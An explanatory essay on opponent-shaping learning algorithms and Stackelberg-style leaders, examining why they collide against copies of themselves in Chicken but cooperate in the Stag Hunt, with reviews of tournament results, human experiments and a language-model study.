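Let *p* and *q* now be the chances that X and Y hunt stag. X's naive gradient is 6*q* − 4, which turns positive at the familiar threshold of *q* = 2/3. Two naive hunters reach the stag only if their starting chances add up to more than 4/3, which happens 22% of the time if the starting points are spread evenly. Looking ahead helps a little, lowering the required sum to 1.21 and raising the success rate to 31% for exact LOLA hunters with a look-ahead rate of 0.01. These percentages depend on using raw probabilities, but Levi and colleagues' plots show the same pattern, with both kinds of learner ending at hare from large regions of starting points.

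Predicting the other hunter perfectly wouldn't solve the problem. Against a best-responding Y, X gets 8 + 2*p* when *p* is above 2/3 and 5 − 4*p* when it is below.

Suppose X starts at *p* = 0.5, where its payoff is 3. A small increase in *p* would lower the payoff, so X moves down to *p* = 0 and stays there with a payoff of 5. It would get more than 9 by jumping past 2/3, but an algorithm that only takes small steps uphill never gets there. The outer maximisation fails because it stops at the nearest peak, even though the inner maximisation is perfect.

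Levi and colleagues designed two algorithms that replace gradient steps with random sampling. SaGa samples only for the inner maximisation. It tries random changes to the other player's strategy, picks the one that would be best for that player, and then takes an ordinary gradient step against the resulting strategy.

In the Impossible Market, the game without an equilibrium, naive learners and exact LOLA learners keep circling, but two SaGa learners settled at (0, 0), the pair of Stackelberg strategies. Judging from the formulas, this is probably because Y's best response pushes X back toward 0. If X moves slightly above 0, Y's best response is about 1.27, and against that X's gradient points back down. If X moves below 0, Y's best response becomes negative and pushes X back up. One small gradient step by Y wouldn't move far enough to have this effect.

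SaSa uses sampling for both maximisations, in four steps:

1. It draws random variations of its own strategy.
2. For each of these, it draws random variations of the other player's strategy and assumes that the other player will choose the one it likes best.
3. It picks the variation of its own strategy that does best against the assumed reply.
4. It moves part of the way towards that variation.

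Because the variations are scattered, some can land past the two-thirds threshold, where hunting stag is the better choice. In the plots of Levi and colleagues, two SaSa hunters consistently reached the stag. SaSa approximates a leader better than LOLA does, which helps in the Stag Hunt because the best commitment for one hunter is also good for the other. In Chicken, the best commitment such a search could find is to go straight.

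## Why should such learners fail against their own copies, and is the argument sound?

Levi and colleagues' argument about self-play has four steps:

1. The algorithm approximates a leader's strategy.
2. In self-play both players run the algorithm, so both approximate a leader's strategy.
3. In a non-coincidental game, the two leaders' strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium, so at least one player would gain by switching.
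4. A player with a positive arrogance penalty also gets less than it expected as a leader.

Levi and colleagues call this a normative theory of why such algorithms should fail. When a learning algorithm reaches a bad outcome, the usual explanation is a fault in its search, such as the small uphill steps that leave two hunters stuck with hare in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the algorithm can search perfectly and still crash, because both it and its copy find the best commitment.

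If this is right, learners that approximate a leader more closely should do worse in self-play. The Tandem game fits this prediction, since two exact LOLA riders who pedal equally do worse the further they look ahead, up to the point where they predict a best response exactly.

The leader's formula explains the pattern because it doesn't include the other player's current strategy. An exact leader predicts what the other player would do and ignores what that player is actually doing, so even a crash doesn't change its strategy. Cruder algorithms start their prediction from the other player's current strategy, which is why LOLA drivers with a very small look-ahead rate back away from a crash.

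### Weak points in the four steps

The first step depends on what "approximates" means. Levi and colleagues show that several algorithms result from replacing the two maximisations with calculations that take less computing. This makes the formulas similar, but it doesn't limit how far the learned strategy may be from $x^*$. Replacing the inner maximisation with zero learning steps gives a naive learner, which doesn't crash in Chicken, so the outcome depends on how far ahead an algorithm looks. It also depends on where the algorithm starts, since exact LOLA drivers with unequal starting points often avoid the crash.

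The same problem arises with SOS. Levi and colleagues first derive it as an approximation to a Stackelberg strategy because it mixes LOLA and LookAhead, but then exclude it from the argument about self-play. If approximating a leader in this loose sense were enough to cause failure, SOS should fail too. Exempting it requires a stricter test in the first step than the derivation provides.

They have a better reason to exclude M-FOS learners that train against each other. M-FOS resembles a leader only as far as its opponent best-responds, and another M-FOS learner may do nothing of the kind. The second step therefore fails for algorithms that learn from the opponent they actually meet. It holds for LOLA, which treats every opponent as a naive learner. (One could also blame the crash on that mistaken belief, and not on leading as such.)

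The third step is true by definition for exact leaders, but instability alone doesn't make an outcome bad. In the Impossible Market, both leaders do better than they expected. Instability also doesn't explain why two copies would stay at a bad outcome, since a player who would gain by switching has a reason to leave. Naive drivers do leave the crash, but LOLA drivers stay there only if each keeps predicting a large concession from the other.

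The arrogance penalty in the fourth step compares a leader's payoff with the payoff it aimed for, which may have been unrealistic. It is more useful to compare the leader's payoff with what two copies could have got. In Chicken this makes little difference, because the mixed equilibrium gives each driver −0.01, which is 99.99 more than the crash, and the penalty is 101. In Bach or Stravinsky the penalty is 2, but the mixed equilibrium gives each friend only 2/3, so each loses 2/3 when both insist. In the Awkward Game both penalties are positive even though the leaders are already playing the only equilibrium.

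The argument is sound for exact leaders in Chicken. For real algorithms, it predicts a tendency to fail against their own copies. This tendency should be stronger the further ahead the algorithms look and the less they react to what the other player is doing.

### Why should self-play count?

A designer could accept all this without being concerned, because an algorithm that leads well against everyone except itself may still be good. Levi and colleagues answer that a malicious opponent could ruin its performance by running the same algorithm. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which hostile users sabotaged.

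Tay's users didn't need a copy of Tay, and an adversary in Chicken doesn't need a copy of LOLA. It only has to keep going straight. This costs the adversary 100 as well, so an opponent who cares about its own payoff would try it only if it expected the other driver to give way. An opponent who wants to do damage at any price can try it against every strategy, and then what counts is the worst that can happen:

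| Strategy | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 |
| Swerve with probability 0.99 | −1.99 |
| Always go straight | −100 |

Fear of malice is therefore a reason to look at a strategy's guaranteed payoff, and self-play is only one way to expose a bad guarantee. Judging strategies by their guarantees and judging them by self-play can also lead to different choices. Always swerving has the best guarantee, and two drivers who always swerve get 0 each, but this isn't an equilibrium, and any opponent who notices that a driver always swerves can exploit it.

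A better case for self-play involves no malice. If an algorithm makes money by leading, other people will want to use it, and the copies will start to meet. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion similarly undermines itself as it spreads through a large population.

How much this matters depends on how often a leader meets another leader. No paper works this out for Chicken, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose a fraction *f* of opponents are followers, who best-respond to whatever they face, and the rest have committed to going straight. A driver who goes straight gets 1 from a follower and −100 from a leader, which averages

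$$f - 100(1 - f) = 101f - 100$$

A driver who uses the mixed-equilibrium strategy, swerving with probability 0.99, gets −1.99 from a leader. A follower is indifferent between its replies to this mixture. If it answers with the same mixture, the driver gets −0.01 from it, and the average is

$$-0.01f - 1.99(1 - f) = 1.98f - 1.99$$

Going straight is better only if 99.02*f* > 98.01, so followers must make up more than about 99% of the population. This threshold changes little with how followers break the tie. It is 99.0% if they always swerve and 97.0% if they always go straight.

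So about one committed leader in a hundred opponents is enough to cancel the benefit of leading, which means a designer should expect leading to pay off only if almost all opponents are followers. With more leaders than that, the mixture does better until followers make up only half the population. Below half, always swerving is the best of the three strategies.

This result comes from the large penalty for a crash. In Baby Chicken, where the penalty is only 3, the same calculation gives a threshold of 50%. In Bach or Stravinsky, once more than half of the others are followers, a friend who always insists does better than one who always gives way. All three games are non-coincidental, but a designer might reasonably ignore self-play in the two milder games.

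The calculation also assumes that the other leaders never adjust. Two LOLA drivers with different starting points may eventually coordinate, so the real threshold could be lower for approximate leaders.

### Choosing an algorithm can be a game of Chicken

If leading is so risky, why would anyone build a leader? Research on "regret" gives a strong reason. A player's regret after *T* rounds is the amount by which the best single action, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually did:

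$$\max_{x'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^x(x', y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^x(x_t, y_t)$$

With a no-regret algorithm, this amount per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets a stricter standard, because the possible gain per round from rules such as "every time I swerved, I should have gone straight" also shrinks towards zero.

Such algorithms are attractive because they come with guarantees against any opponent, but they make good followers. Suppose X plays the same strategy every round. Y's regret grows each time it doesn't best-respond, so a no-regret Y must end up best-responding in nearly all rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) points out that X can therefore secure its Stackelberg baseline just by playing its Stackelberg strategy. (If the best response isn't unique, X may have to adjust its strategy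 slightly to break the tie.) Against a no-swap-regret learner, no other strategy earns X more in the long run. Against some weaker no-regret learners, X can earn more by changing its strategy over time.

Brown and colleagues then consider a "metagame" in which both players choose an algorithm before the first round and stick to it. When is it stable for both to choose a no-swap-regret learner? Two such learners end up, on average, at a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, of the kind a traffic light might produce, in which neither player gains by disobeying its own signal. Either player could switch to leading and collect its Stackelberg baseline. So a stable pair of learners exists only if some correlated equilibrium already gives both players their baselines. (The proof assumes that an action which is sometimes a best response is sometimes the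 only one.)

In the Stag Hunt such an equilibrium exists, because "both hunt stag" gives both hunters the 10 that a leader expects. But two learners may also settle on hare, so not every pair of learners is stable. In Chicken both baselines are 1 and the two drivers' payoffs never total more than 0, so at least one of two learning drivers always has a reason to start leading.

Chicken therefore reappears one level up. The table shows long-run averages when each driver can either learn without swap regret or commit to going straight, assuming that two learners manage to take turns:

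| | Y learns | Y leads |
|---|---|---|
| **X learns** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **X leads** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

These are the payoffs of the original game. Two designers who each want the best reply to a learning opponent will both build leaders.

Brown and colleagues' condition is nearly the same as Stackelberg-solvability, the 1980 condition that one outcome is best for both players as leaders. They prove that in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, no pair of no-swap-regret learners is stable. The Awkward Game is one of these games. It counts as coincidental by the 2024 definition, but no correlated equilibrium gives X 2.6 and Y 4.25, so at least one player would always rather lead. The older definition is better for predicting who will be tempted to lead.

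Leading requires knowledge that a learner can do without. To find its best commitment, X must either know Y's payoffs or try out strategies and watch how Y replies. Experimenting can be very slow against common no-regret algorithms that favour whatever action has earned the most so far. To see how such a learner replies to a new strategy, X may have to play that strategy long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds, so each test takes longer than the last. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds X needs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

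### Can both players secure the leader's payoff?

A difference in knowledge might determine which player leads. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study a similar choice of algorithms, but the players may be unsure which game they are playing. The game is drawn at random, each player gets a private hint about it, and the players then repeat that game for many rounds.

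If one player knows the game for certain, there is always an equilibrium of algorithms in which that player gets its Stackelberg baseline. This player, the leader, plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, while the other, the learner, runs a no-swap-regret algorithm. Neither has a reason to change, because the learner is close to a best response to the leader's fixed strategy, and the leader can't get more than its baseline against such a learner.

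The less informed player has no such guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct two equally likely games in which that player's own payoffs are identical, so it can tell them apart only by its hint and the informed player's behavior. In both games, the informed player prefers the outcome that the less informed player would choose as leader in the first game. The informed player therefore always behaves as if the first game were the real one, and the less informed player's average payoff is below its baseline in every equilibrium. Such a pair of games exists for any hint that is not perfectly reliable.

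If neither player is certain at the start which game they are playing, the better-informed one can do worse. The player with the poorer hint may learn which game it is after one round, if that player's payoffs differ between the two games and the other's don't.

These results explain failures that come from ignorance, but both drivers in Chicken know the whole payoff table. The first result therefore applies to each driver in turn, so X leads in one equilibrium of algorithms and Y leads in another. No equilibrium gives both drivers a payoff of 1, because no outcome does. A leader paired with a learner is stable, but two copies of the same algorithm can't form that pair unless the algorithm gives them different roles.

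### Do people reason like leaders?

Psychologists had already studied this pattern of reasoning in people. Colman and Bacharach (1997) proposed that players in simultaneous games use a "Stackelberg heuristic", assuming that the other player will anticipate their thinking and respond to it. They called a game Stackelberg-soluble if the strategies that two such players choose form a Nash equilibrium. Levi and colleagues defined a coincidental game the same way in 2024, but they don't cite the earlier paper.

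Colman and Bacharach wanted to explain why people so readily settle on an equilibrium that is best for everyone, even though the standard assumptions of game theory don't justify doing so. They suggest that evidentialist reasoning, in which a player treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do, may justify the heuristic. But when a player faces an exact copy in Chicken, the same reasoning recommends the opposite of the heuristic, because going straight is excellent evidence that the copy is going straight too.

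A later version of the theory adds the condition that each best response be unique, which excludes ties like those in the Awkward Game. It still requires the two strategies to form an equilibrium, a condition called the "Nash filter", and makes no prediction for games that fail it. A person who reasons this way works out what two leaders would do and then checks whether it makes sense for both to do it, a check that LOLA and the Good Shepherd don't include.

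*Stackelberg reasoning in mixed-motive games* (Colman and Stirk, 1998) reports an early test in which 100 people played all 12 strategically distinct symmetric games with two actions. Nine were soluble, including the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three that weren't included Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, a close relative of Bach or Stravinsky. People significantly preferred the leader's strategy in the soluble games. But in six of those nine it was also a dominant strategy, so they had a good reason to choose it without thinking about leading.

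Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, tried to remove this problem by using three-action games in which the leader's strategy was not strictly dominant. In their first experiment, 72 students and employees at the University of Leicester played 12 games for small sums of money, each with the same partner. The researchers excluded from their analysis two games in which the leader's strategy was never worse than the alternatives. The second experiment had 127 participants and 14 new games with no dominated strategies. Participants learned nothing about the other players' choices until the end, and their pay depended on one game picked at random.

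| | Soluble games | Leader's strategy chosen | Non-soluble games | Leader's strategy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 6 | 65.44% | 4 | 59.38% |
| Experiment 2 | 7 | 67.38% | 7 | 46.26% |

Random choice would give 33%. The difference between soluble and non-soluble games was statistically significant only in the second experiment, although the paper's discussion claims it for both. The share of people who chose the leader's strategy also varied widely among the second experiment's non-soluble games, from 59–71% in three games to 26–36% in the other four. If people do apply a Nash filter, many apply it unreliably.

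People who choose the leader's strategy may not be reasoning as leaders. In most of the soluble games, a player who wanted the largest total for the pair would have made the same choice, and in about half, so would a player who assumed that the other picks at random. Pulford and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric games can't separate these explanations. The results suggest that people wanted the largest total, because only 21%, 40% and 28% chose the leader's strategy in the three soluble games where two leaders would get 1 each.

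The participants in the second experiment also wrote a reason for every choice, 1,778 in all. The most common kind was a guess about what the other player would do, which made up 24% of reasons in soluble games and 31% in non-soluble ones. Pulford and colleagues count this as weak support for their theory, which requires people to think about the other player's choice. But one of their typical examples is "The red person may choose B for highest return so I choose A". That participant is predicting the other player's move and responding to it, as a follower would, whereas a leader would have considered how the red person would respond to A.

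## Do experiments bear the argument out?

### Exact LOLA in Chicken

Levi and colleagues tested their argument by running exact LOLA in Chicken over 100 trials, with a step size of 0.1 and a look-ahead rate of 25. Exact LOLA got the best payoff available to a leader when it played a naive learner, but ended in the crash outcome when it played a copy of itself.

This result matches the argument's prediction, but it covers only one algorithm at one very high look-ahead rate. *COLA* used the same payoffs with a rate of 0.5, where exact LOLA avoided the crash but Taylor LOLA and SOS did not. Levi and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their argument, but the fit is poor, because exact LOLA, the algorithm they tested themselves, didn't fail, and SOS, which they exempt from the argument, did.

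A short calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows that both results for exact LOLA can be right. Suppose the drivers store their strategies as log-odds, and both go straight 98% of the time. At a look-ahead rate of 0.5, each predicts that the other will go straight 95% of the time. A crash still looks very likely, so both back off. At a rate of 25, each predicts that the other will swerve almost every time, so both keep going straight. They would make the same prediction from nearly any starting point, so random starting strategies do little to make them behave differently. The step sizes also differ, because *COLA* uses the look-ahead rate as the step size, but how much each driver expects the other to back off probably matters most.

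### Is a false belief about the copy to blame?

A LOLA learner models the other player as a naive learner. This model is wrong when the other player is a copy, because the copy is also trying to shape the learner. Letcher and colleagues suggested that this error causes LOLA's arrogance. If they were right, a better model of the other player would fix the problem, and leading itself would be harmless.

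One possible fix is higher-order reasoning. Second-order LOLA models the other player as an ordinary LOLA learner, third-order LOLA models it as a second-order learner, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, the limit is a learner that predicts its copy correctly. But they may not converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each order.

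COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks for the correct prediction directly. Let $f^x(x, y)$ and $f^y(x, y)$ be the changes that the two players make to their strategies when they are currently at *x* and *y*, and let *a* be the look-ahead rate. The two update rules are consistent if

$$f^x = a \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} R^x(x, \; y + f^y), \qquad f^y = a \, \frac{\partial}{\partial y} R^y(x + f^x, \; y)$$

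for every *x* and *y*. Each player then takes a step uphill given what the other will really do, including how the other's step depends on its own strategy. COLA represents the two rules with neural networks, draws random pairs of strategies, and trains the networks to shrink the difference between the two sides of each equation. The remaining difference, the consistency loss, is zero if each player predicts the other perfectly.

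In Chicken, *COLA* reports these results at a look-ahead rate of 0.5:

| Algorithm | Tries to influence the other's step? | Consistency loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor LOLA | yes | – | crash |
| SOS | partly | 475 | crash |
| Exact LOLA | yes | 643 | no crash |
| Fourth-order LOLA | yes | 4,320 | no crash |
| CGD | no | 2,330 | no crash |
| COLA | yes | 0.03 | no crash |

Competitive gradient descent (CGD) is a higher-order form of LookAhead, so it predicts the other player's step without trying to influence it. If false predictions were enough to cause a crash, CGD and fourth-order LOLA should have crashed first, since their losses are the largest. COLA avoided the crash, but so did three algorithms whose predictions were far off, so the experiment gives little reason to credit COLA's consistency for avoiding it.

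The Tandem game, where two riders pedal with forces *x* and *y*, gives a cleaner test. Every pair of forces that adds up to 1 is a stable fixed point, which is roughly a point where naive learners come to rest and small disturbances don't drive them away. LOLA riders leave these points and pedal too hard. *COLA* proves that consistent riders can leave them too.

For a look-ahead rate of 1, one consistent solution is for each rider to change its force by

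$$f = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x + y - 2)$$

To check this, suppose X expects Y to follow the rule. The predicted total force is then (*x* + *y*)/2 + 1, so X expects a payoff of

$$-\left(\frac{x + y}{2} + 1\right)^2 + 2x$$

The slope of this in *x* is −½(*x* + *y* − 2), which is the rule. But at the equilibrium, where the total force is 1, both riders following the rule add ½ and so move away from it. They come to rest at a total of 2. If they pedal equally, each gets −2 there, compared with 0 at the equilibrium.

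Both riders push too hard here, even though each has a correct model of the other. X knows that Y will ease off by half a unit for every extra unit of force from X, so part of X's gain from pushing harder comes from Y's loss. Y knows the same about X.

*COLA* gives the solutions for other rates too, and from these we can work out how much of LOLA's loss comes from the false belief. The table shows what each rider gets at rest if both pedal equally, with forces of at most 3:

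| Look-ahead rate | Exact LOLA | Consistent riders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −30 | −1 |

(The game has a second set of consistent solutions, with much more violent updates. The one used here makes the riders settle down.)

So both explanations are partly right. Correcting the false belief removes about half of the loss at a look-ahead rate of 0.1 and nearly all of it at 0.5. But the remaining loss grows with the rate and comes from each rider's attempt to use its influence on the other. *COLA* likewise concludes that opponent shaping can be arrogant even when it is consistent.

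Consistency helped in the Ultimatum Game, another non-coincidental game. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA was the only algorithm that reliably reached the fair split, but at low rates all the algorithms ended at the unfair one.

### A tournament with Chicken and the Stag Hunt

Most of these experiments test close relatives of LOLA in games where everyone expected trouble. A better test would compare several kinds of leader in both a coincidental and a non-coincidental game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, although they ran it to evaluate their own algorithm, DUOS, and don't discuss non-coincidental games.

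They held a tournament in each of five games and also paired each algorithm with a copy of itself. In the games with two actions, a pair of players meets for 50 matches of 20 rounds, and each player can change its strategy between matches. Lee and colleagues call this series a lifetime, and they ran 128 lifetimes for every pairing of trained players. Their version of Chicken is much milder than the one with a crash worth −100:

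| | Y swerves | Y goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **X swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A leader still goes straight and expects 4. Two leaders get 0 each, so the arrogance penalty is 4, although either could gain only 1 by swerving. In their Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the one who hunts hare gets 3. A leader commits to stag because 4 is the highest payoff, and two leaders each get the 4 they expect.

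Four of the entrants behave like leaders towards a naive learner. LOLA-OM is LOLA with a model of the other player's strategy, fitted to the actions it observes. POLA-OM adds the same kind of model to POLA, a refinement of LOLA, and may take thousands of small steps to compute each update. Lee and colleagues built this version themselves and mark its name with an asterisk. M-FOS and SHAPER learned by trial and error, and here they trained only against naive learners. Reciprocator is different because its own reward depends partly on the other player's payoffs.

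The table shows each entrant's average payoff per round against a naive learner, followed by its self-play score. The self-play scores run from 0 for the worst entrant in a game to 1 for the best:

| | Chicken, against naive | Chicken, self-play | Stag Hunt, against naive | Stag Hunt, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | – | 0.848 | – | 0.101 |
| LOLA-OM | 3.18 | 0.516 | 3.74 | 0.554 |
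| POLA-OM | 3.87 | 0.079 | 3.76 | 0.782 |
| M-FOS | 3.91 | 0.073 | 3.93 | 0.970 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0 | 3.82 | 1 |
| Reciprocator | 2.69 | 0.804 | 1.92 | 0 |
| DUOS | 3.51 | 1 | 3.36 | 0.883 |

The ranking of the five learners by self-play score in Chicken is exactly reversed in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the naive learner scores highest and SHAPER lowest.

The argument about non-coincidental games predicts the pattern in the table, because going straight works only against a driver who gives way, while hunting stag works with either a follower or another leader. If leaders were just bad at playing with copies of themselves, they should do badly in both games, and if they were just better learners, they should do well in both.

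The scores also fit the idea that learners that come closer to acting as leaders do worse in self-play. M-FOS, SHAPER and POLA-OM score almost the full 4 against a naive driver but close to 0 in self-play. LOLA-OM scores only 3.18 against the same opponent and does much better against itself. The differences among the three strongest leaders are too small to mean much, especially since Lee and colleagues give no error bars for single games.

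### Leaders against other leaders

A normalised score shows how an algorithm did relative to the worst and best entrants, not its raw payoff. SHAPER's 0 in Chicken could reflect a crash in every round or something milder, and we can't tell which because Lee and colleagues report raw self-play payoffs only for DUOS.

DUOS's payoffs do allow some bounds. In Chicken it averaged 2.92 in self-play, the top of the scale, and no score can be below 0, so two naive drivers must have averaged at least 2.47 each. If one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, they average 2.5, so the bound fits the earlier finding that naive drivers settle on a pure equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, DUOS's score of 0.883 corresponds to an average payoff of 3.80, and no pair can average more than 4, so the whole scale covers at most about 1.7 points.

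The raw payoffs for pairs of *different* leaders are more informative:

| Pairing | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |
| M-FOS and POLA-OM | 0.15, 0.09 | 3.89, 3.92 |
| SHAPER and POLA-OM | 0.11, 0.03 | 3.91, 3.93 |
| LOLA-OM and M-FOS | 0.11, 0.38 | 3.83, 3.77 |
| LOLA-OM and SHAPER | 0.06, 0.23 | 3.68, 3.63 |
| LOLA-OM and POLA-OM | 0.40, 0.51 | 3.51, 3.53 |

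In any round without a crash, the two drivers score at least 5 in total. M-FOS and SHAPER averaged a combined 0.32, so they crashed in at least 93% of rounds. Even LOLA-OM and POLA-OM, the pairing that crashed least, did so in at least 81%. In the Stag Hunt, the same algorithms scored close to the maximum of 4.

M-FOS and SHAPER also collide with each other, even though they are different algorithms with different networks, so players don't have to be identical to collide. This matters for the self-play scores because Lee and colleagues paired each trained player with an exact copy from the same training run, and such copies might collide just because they are identical. The argument is about two leaders, and self-play is one way to pair them.

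In this population, the leaders scored lower in Chicken than the naive learner. Averaged over all opponents except copies, M-FOS and POLA-OM got 1.34, SHAPER got 1.35, and the naive learner got 1.53. The leaders' gains against the few opponents that gave way didn't make up for the crashes.

More information about the opponent didn't prevent the crashes either. M-FOS is given the other player's strategy after every match, and SHAPER keeps a memory of the whole lifetime. Both could in principle detect that the other driver never swerves, but neither had trained against such a driver, which Lee and colleagues suggest is why they crashed. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM have no comparable training, but their formulas assume a naive opponent.

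The tournament therefore can't separate the effect of leading from that of a false belief about the opponent, since all four leaders also have such a belief. Testing M-FOS trained against other M-FOS learners might separate the two, but Lee and colleagues report no Chicken score for that version.

The comparison also rests on only one game of each class. SHAPER was added to Chicken and the Stag Hunt after Lee and colleagues had computed the first scores, and removing it changes the tournament ranking in Chicken, but not the order of the other algorithms' self-play scores. Some baselines are also imperfect reproductions. Lee and colleagues excluded two algorithms whose published results they couldn't reproduce, and SHAPER fell slightly short of its target in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

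### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma should resemble Chicken, because a leader can extort a follower but two extortioners end up defecting on each other. The results are less clear:

| | Against naive | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | – | 0.031 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 0.428 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 0.327 |
| POLA-OM | 3.75 | 0.058 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 0.005 |
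| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 0.621 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 1 |

Again, among the four leaders, those that score higher against a naive learner do worse against copies of themselves. M-FOS scores 3.88 against a naive learner, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and has almost the lowest self-play score.

But the naive learner does nearly as badly, and LOLA-OM and SHAPER do better than the naive learner. Leading can't make self-play much worse here, because naive learners already tend to defect on each other. M-FOS's low score fits the argument, but M-FOS would also score low if it had simply failed to learn cooperation. Two other entrants break the pattern. One is a version of M-FOS that sees the moves of the last match instead of the other player's strategy, and the other is a reconstruction of the COALA-PG algorithm. Both do worse than M-FOS against a naive learner but still score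 below 0.1 in self-play.

The fifth game is the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. SHAPER scores highest against naive learners, at 0.534 per step, and lowest in self-play. M-FOS scores 0.411 against naive learners and 0.774 in self-play, where the naive learner scores 0.900. From the raw payoffs that Lee and colleagues give for other pairs, we estimate that two SHAPER players each lose roughly 0.2 per step, while two naive learners roughly break even. This looks like the failure in Chicken, although nobody has worked out whether the Coin Game is non-coincidental.

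### DUOS, the exception

DUOS doesn't fit the trade-off. It exploits naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma better than any other entrant and has the best self-play score in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game.

DUOS ("Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping") learns its update rule, whereas researchers wrote LOLA's by hand. After each match, one neural network updates a second, smaller network that selects the player's actions. The first network stays fixed after training, and its only inputs are the player's own payoffs and the actions in the match, so it has no access to the other player's strategy or payoffs. Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the player's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. In the first stage, 40% of the weight went to matches against a copy of DUOS, 40% to matches against naive learners and the rest to matches against players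 who nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. Later stages added opponents that had learned to exploit DUOS.

When DUOS plays the naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner ends up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperates in 16.4%. DUOS achieves this by changing its strategy as it goes, whereas a Stackelberg leader would commit to one. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's final strategy and used it from the first match, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. When DUOS plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end.

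The Chicken result is more surprising because this DUOS had never trained on Chicken. Lee and colleagues applied the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing it. DUOS scored 3.51 against a naive driver, close to a leader's 4, and 2.92 against its own copy, close to the 3 that each driver gets if both always swerve.

This doesn't refute the argument, because DUOS has a different aim when it trains against its copy. The leader's formula contains only the leader's own payoff, whereas Lee and colleagues credit each copy with the average of both payoffs. Defecting on a cooperating copy then earns 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so there is no longer any gain from exploiting the copy.

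The averaging needn't imply any concern for the other player. Lee and colleagues later trained a version of DUOS on self-play alone, with the same averaged credit. They point out that in a symmetric game, the average measures how a change to the shared rule affects the expected payoff of a single copy, so a selfish learner can use it to work out what happens if its copy makes the same change. LOLA drivers lack this information when each expects the other to give way. No version of DUOS was trained with separate credit, so we can't tell how much of its success in self-play comes from the averaging and how much from simply meeting copies.

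DUOS also crashes when it meets a committed leader. It scored only 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER because neither side gave way. A version trained on Chicken itself did give way. It scored 0.98 against M-FOS and did almost as well as the original in self-play (2.90). But giving way rewards the leader. In a field without SHAPER, M-FOS's average score over all its opponents rose from 1.60 to 2.31 when this version replaced the original.

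### Language models in Chicken

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, moved these experiments to language models. They trained copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about two billion parameters, to play repeated games. The prompt describes the game and the previous round, and the model answers with a single letter, S for swerve or G for go straight. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn more reward.

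Garcia Segura and colleagues trained ten pairs of naive learners of this kind on Chicken, with both learners updating after every episode of 20 rounds. Each pair settled on one of the two pure equilibria, which agrees with the earlier calculation for simple naive drivers.

They then replaced one player with a shaper, which adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Its prompt also contains a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, so it can track the other player's learning. It updates only after five episodes, while the naive driver updates after each one. The shaper learned to guide the naive driver into the equilibrium that favours the shaper, as M-FOS does.

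The paper's two core set-ups pair a naive learner with another naive learner or with a shaper, so they don't show what happens when two shapers meet. If the argument applies to them too, two shapers that had each learned to go straight against naive drivers should crash. The experiments also show little about models that reason before they act, because Garcia Segura and colleagues deliberately left out written reasoning. A model that can reason about its opponent might recognize that it is facing a copy.

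## Can a leader with a different aim avoid the collision?

Two leaders crash in Chicken because each looks for the commitment that would bring it the highest payoff if the other gave way. Levi and colleagues still have the leader assume that the other player will best-respond selfishly, but they let it aim for something other than its own highest payoff, such as an equal outcome.

### Three aims for a leader

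A welfare function *w* scores an outcome and may depend on both players' payoffs. A player's welfare equilibrium strategy is the commitment that gets the best score after the other player has best-responded:

$$x^*_{\text{WE}} = \arg\max_x w^x(x, y^*(x)), \qquad y^*_{\text{WE}} = \arg\max_y w^y(x^*(y), y)$$

Levi and colleagues try three welfare functions, given here for X:

- **Greedy:** $R^x(x, y)$, X's own payoff
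- **Egalitarian:** $\min(R^x(x, y), R^y(x, y))$, the payoff of whoever is worse off
- **Fairness:** $-|R^x(x, y) - R^y(x, y)|$, which is highest when the gap between the payoffs is smallest

With the greedy function, the definition becomes the formula for the Stackelberg strategy, so an ordinary leader is a special case. The fairness function gives the same value to every outcome in which the players are equally well off, even if they all do badly.

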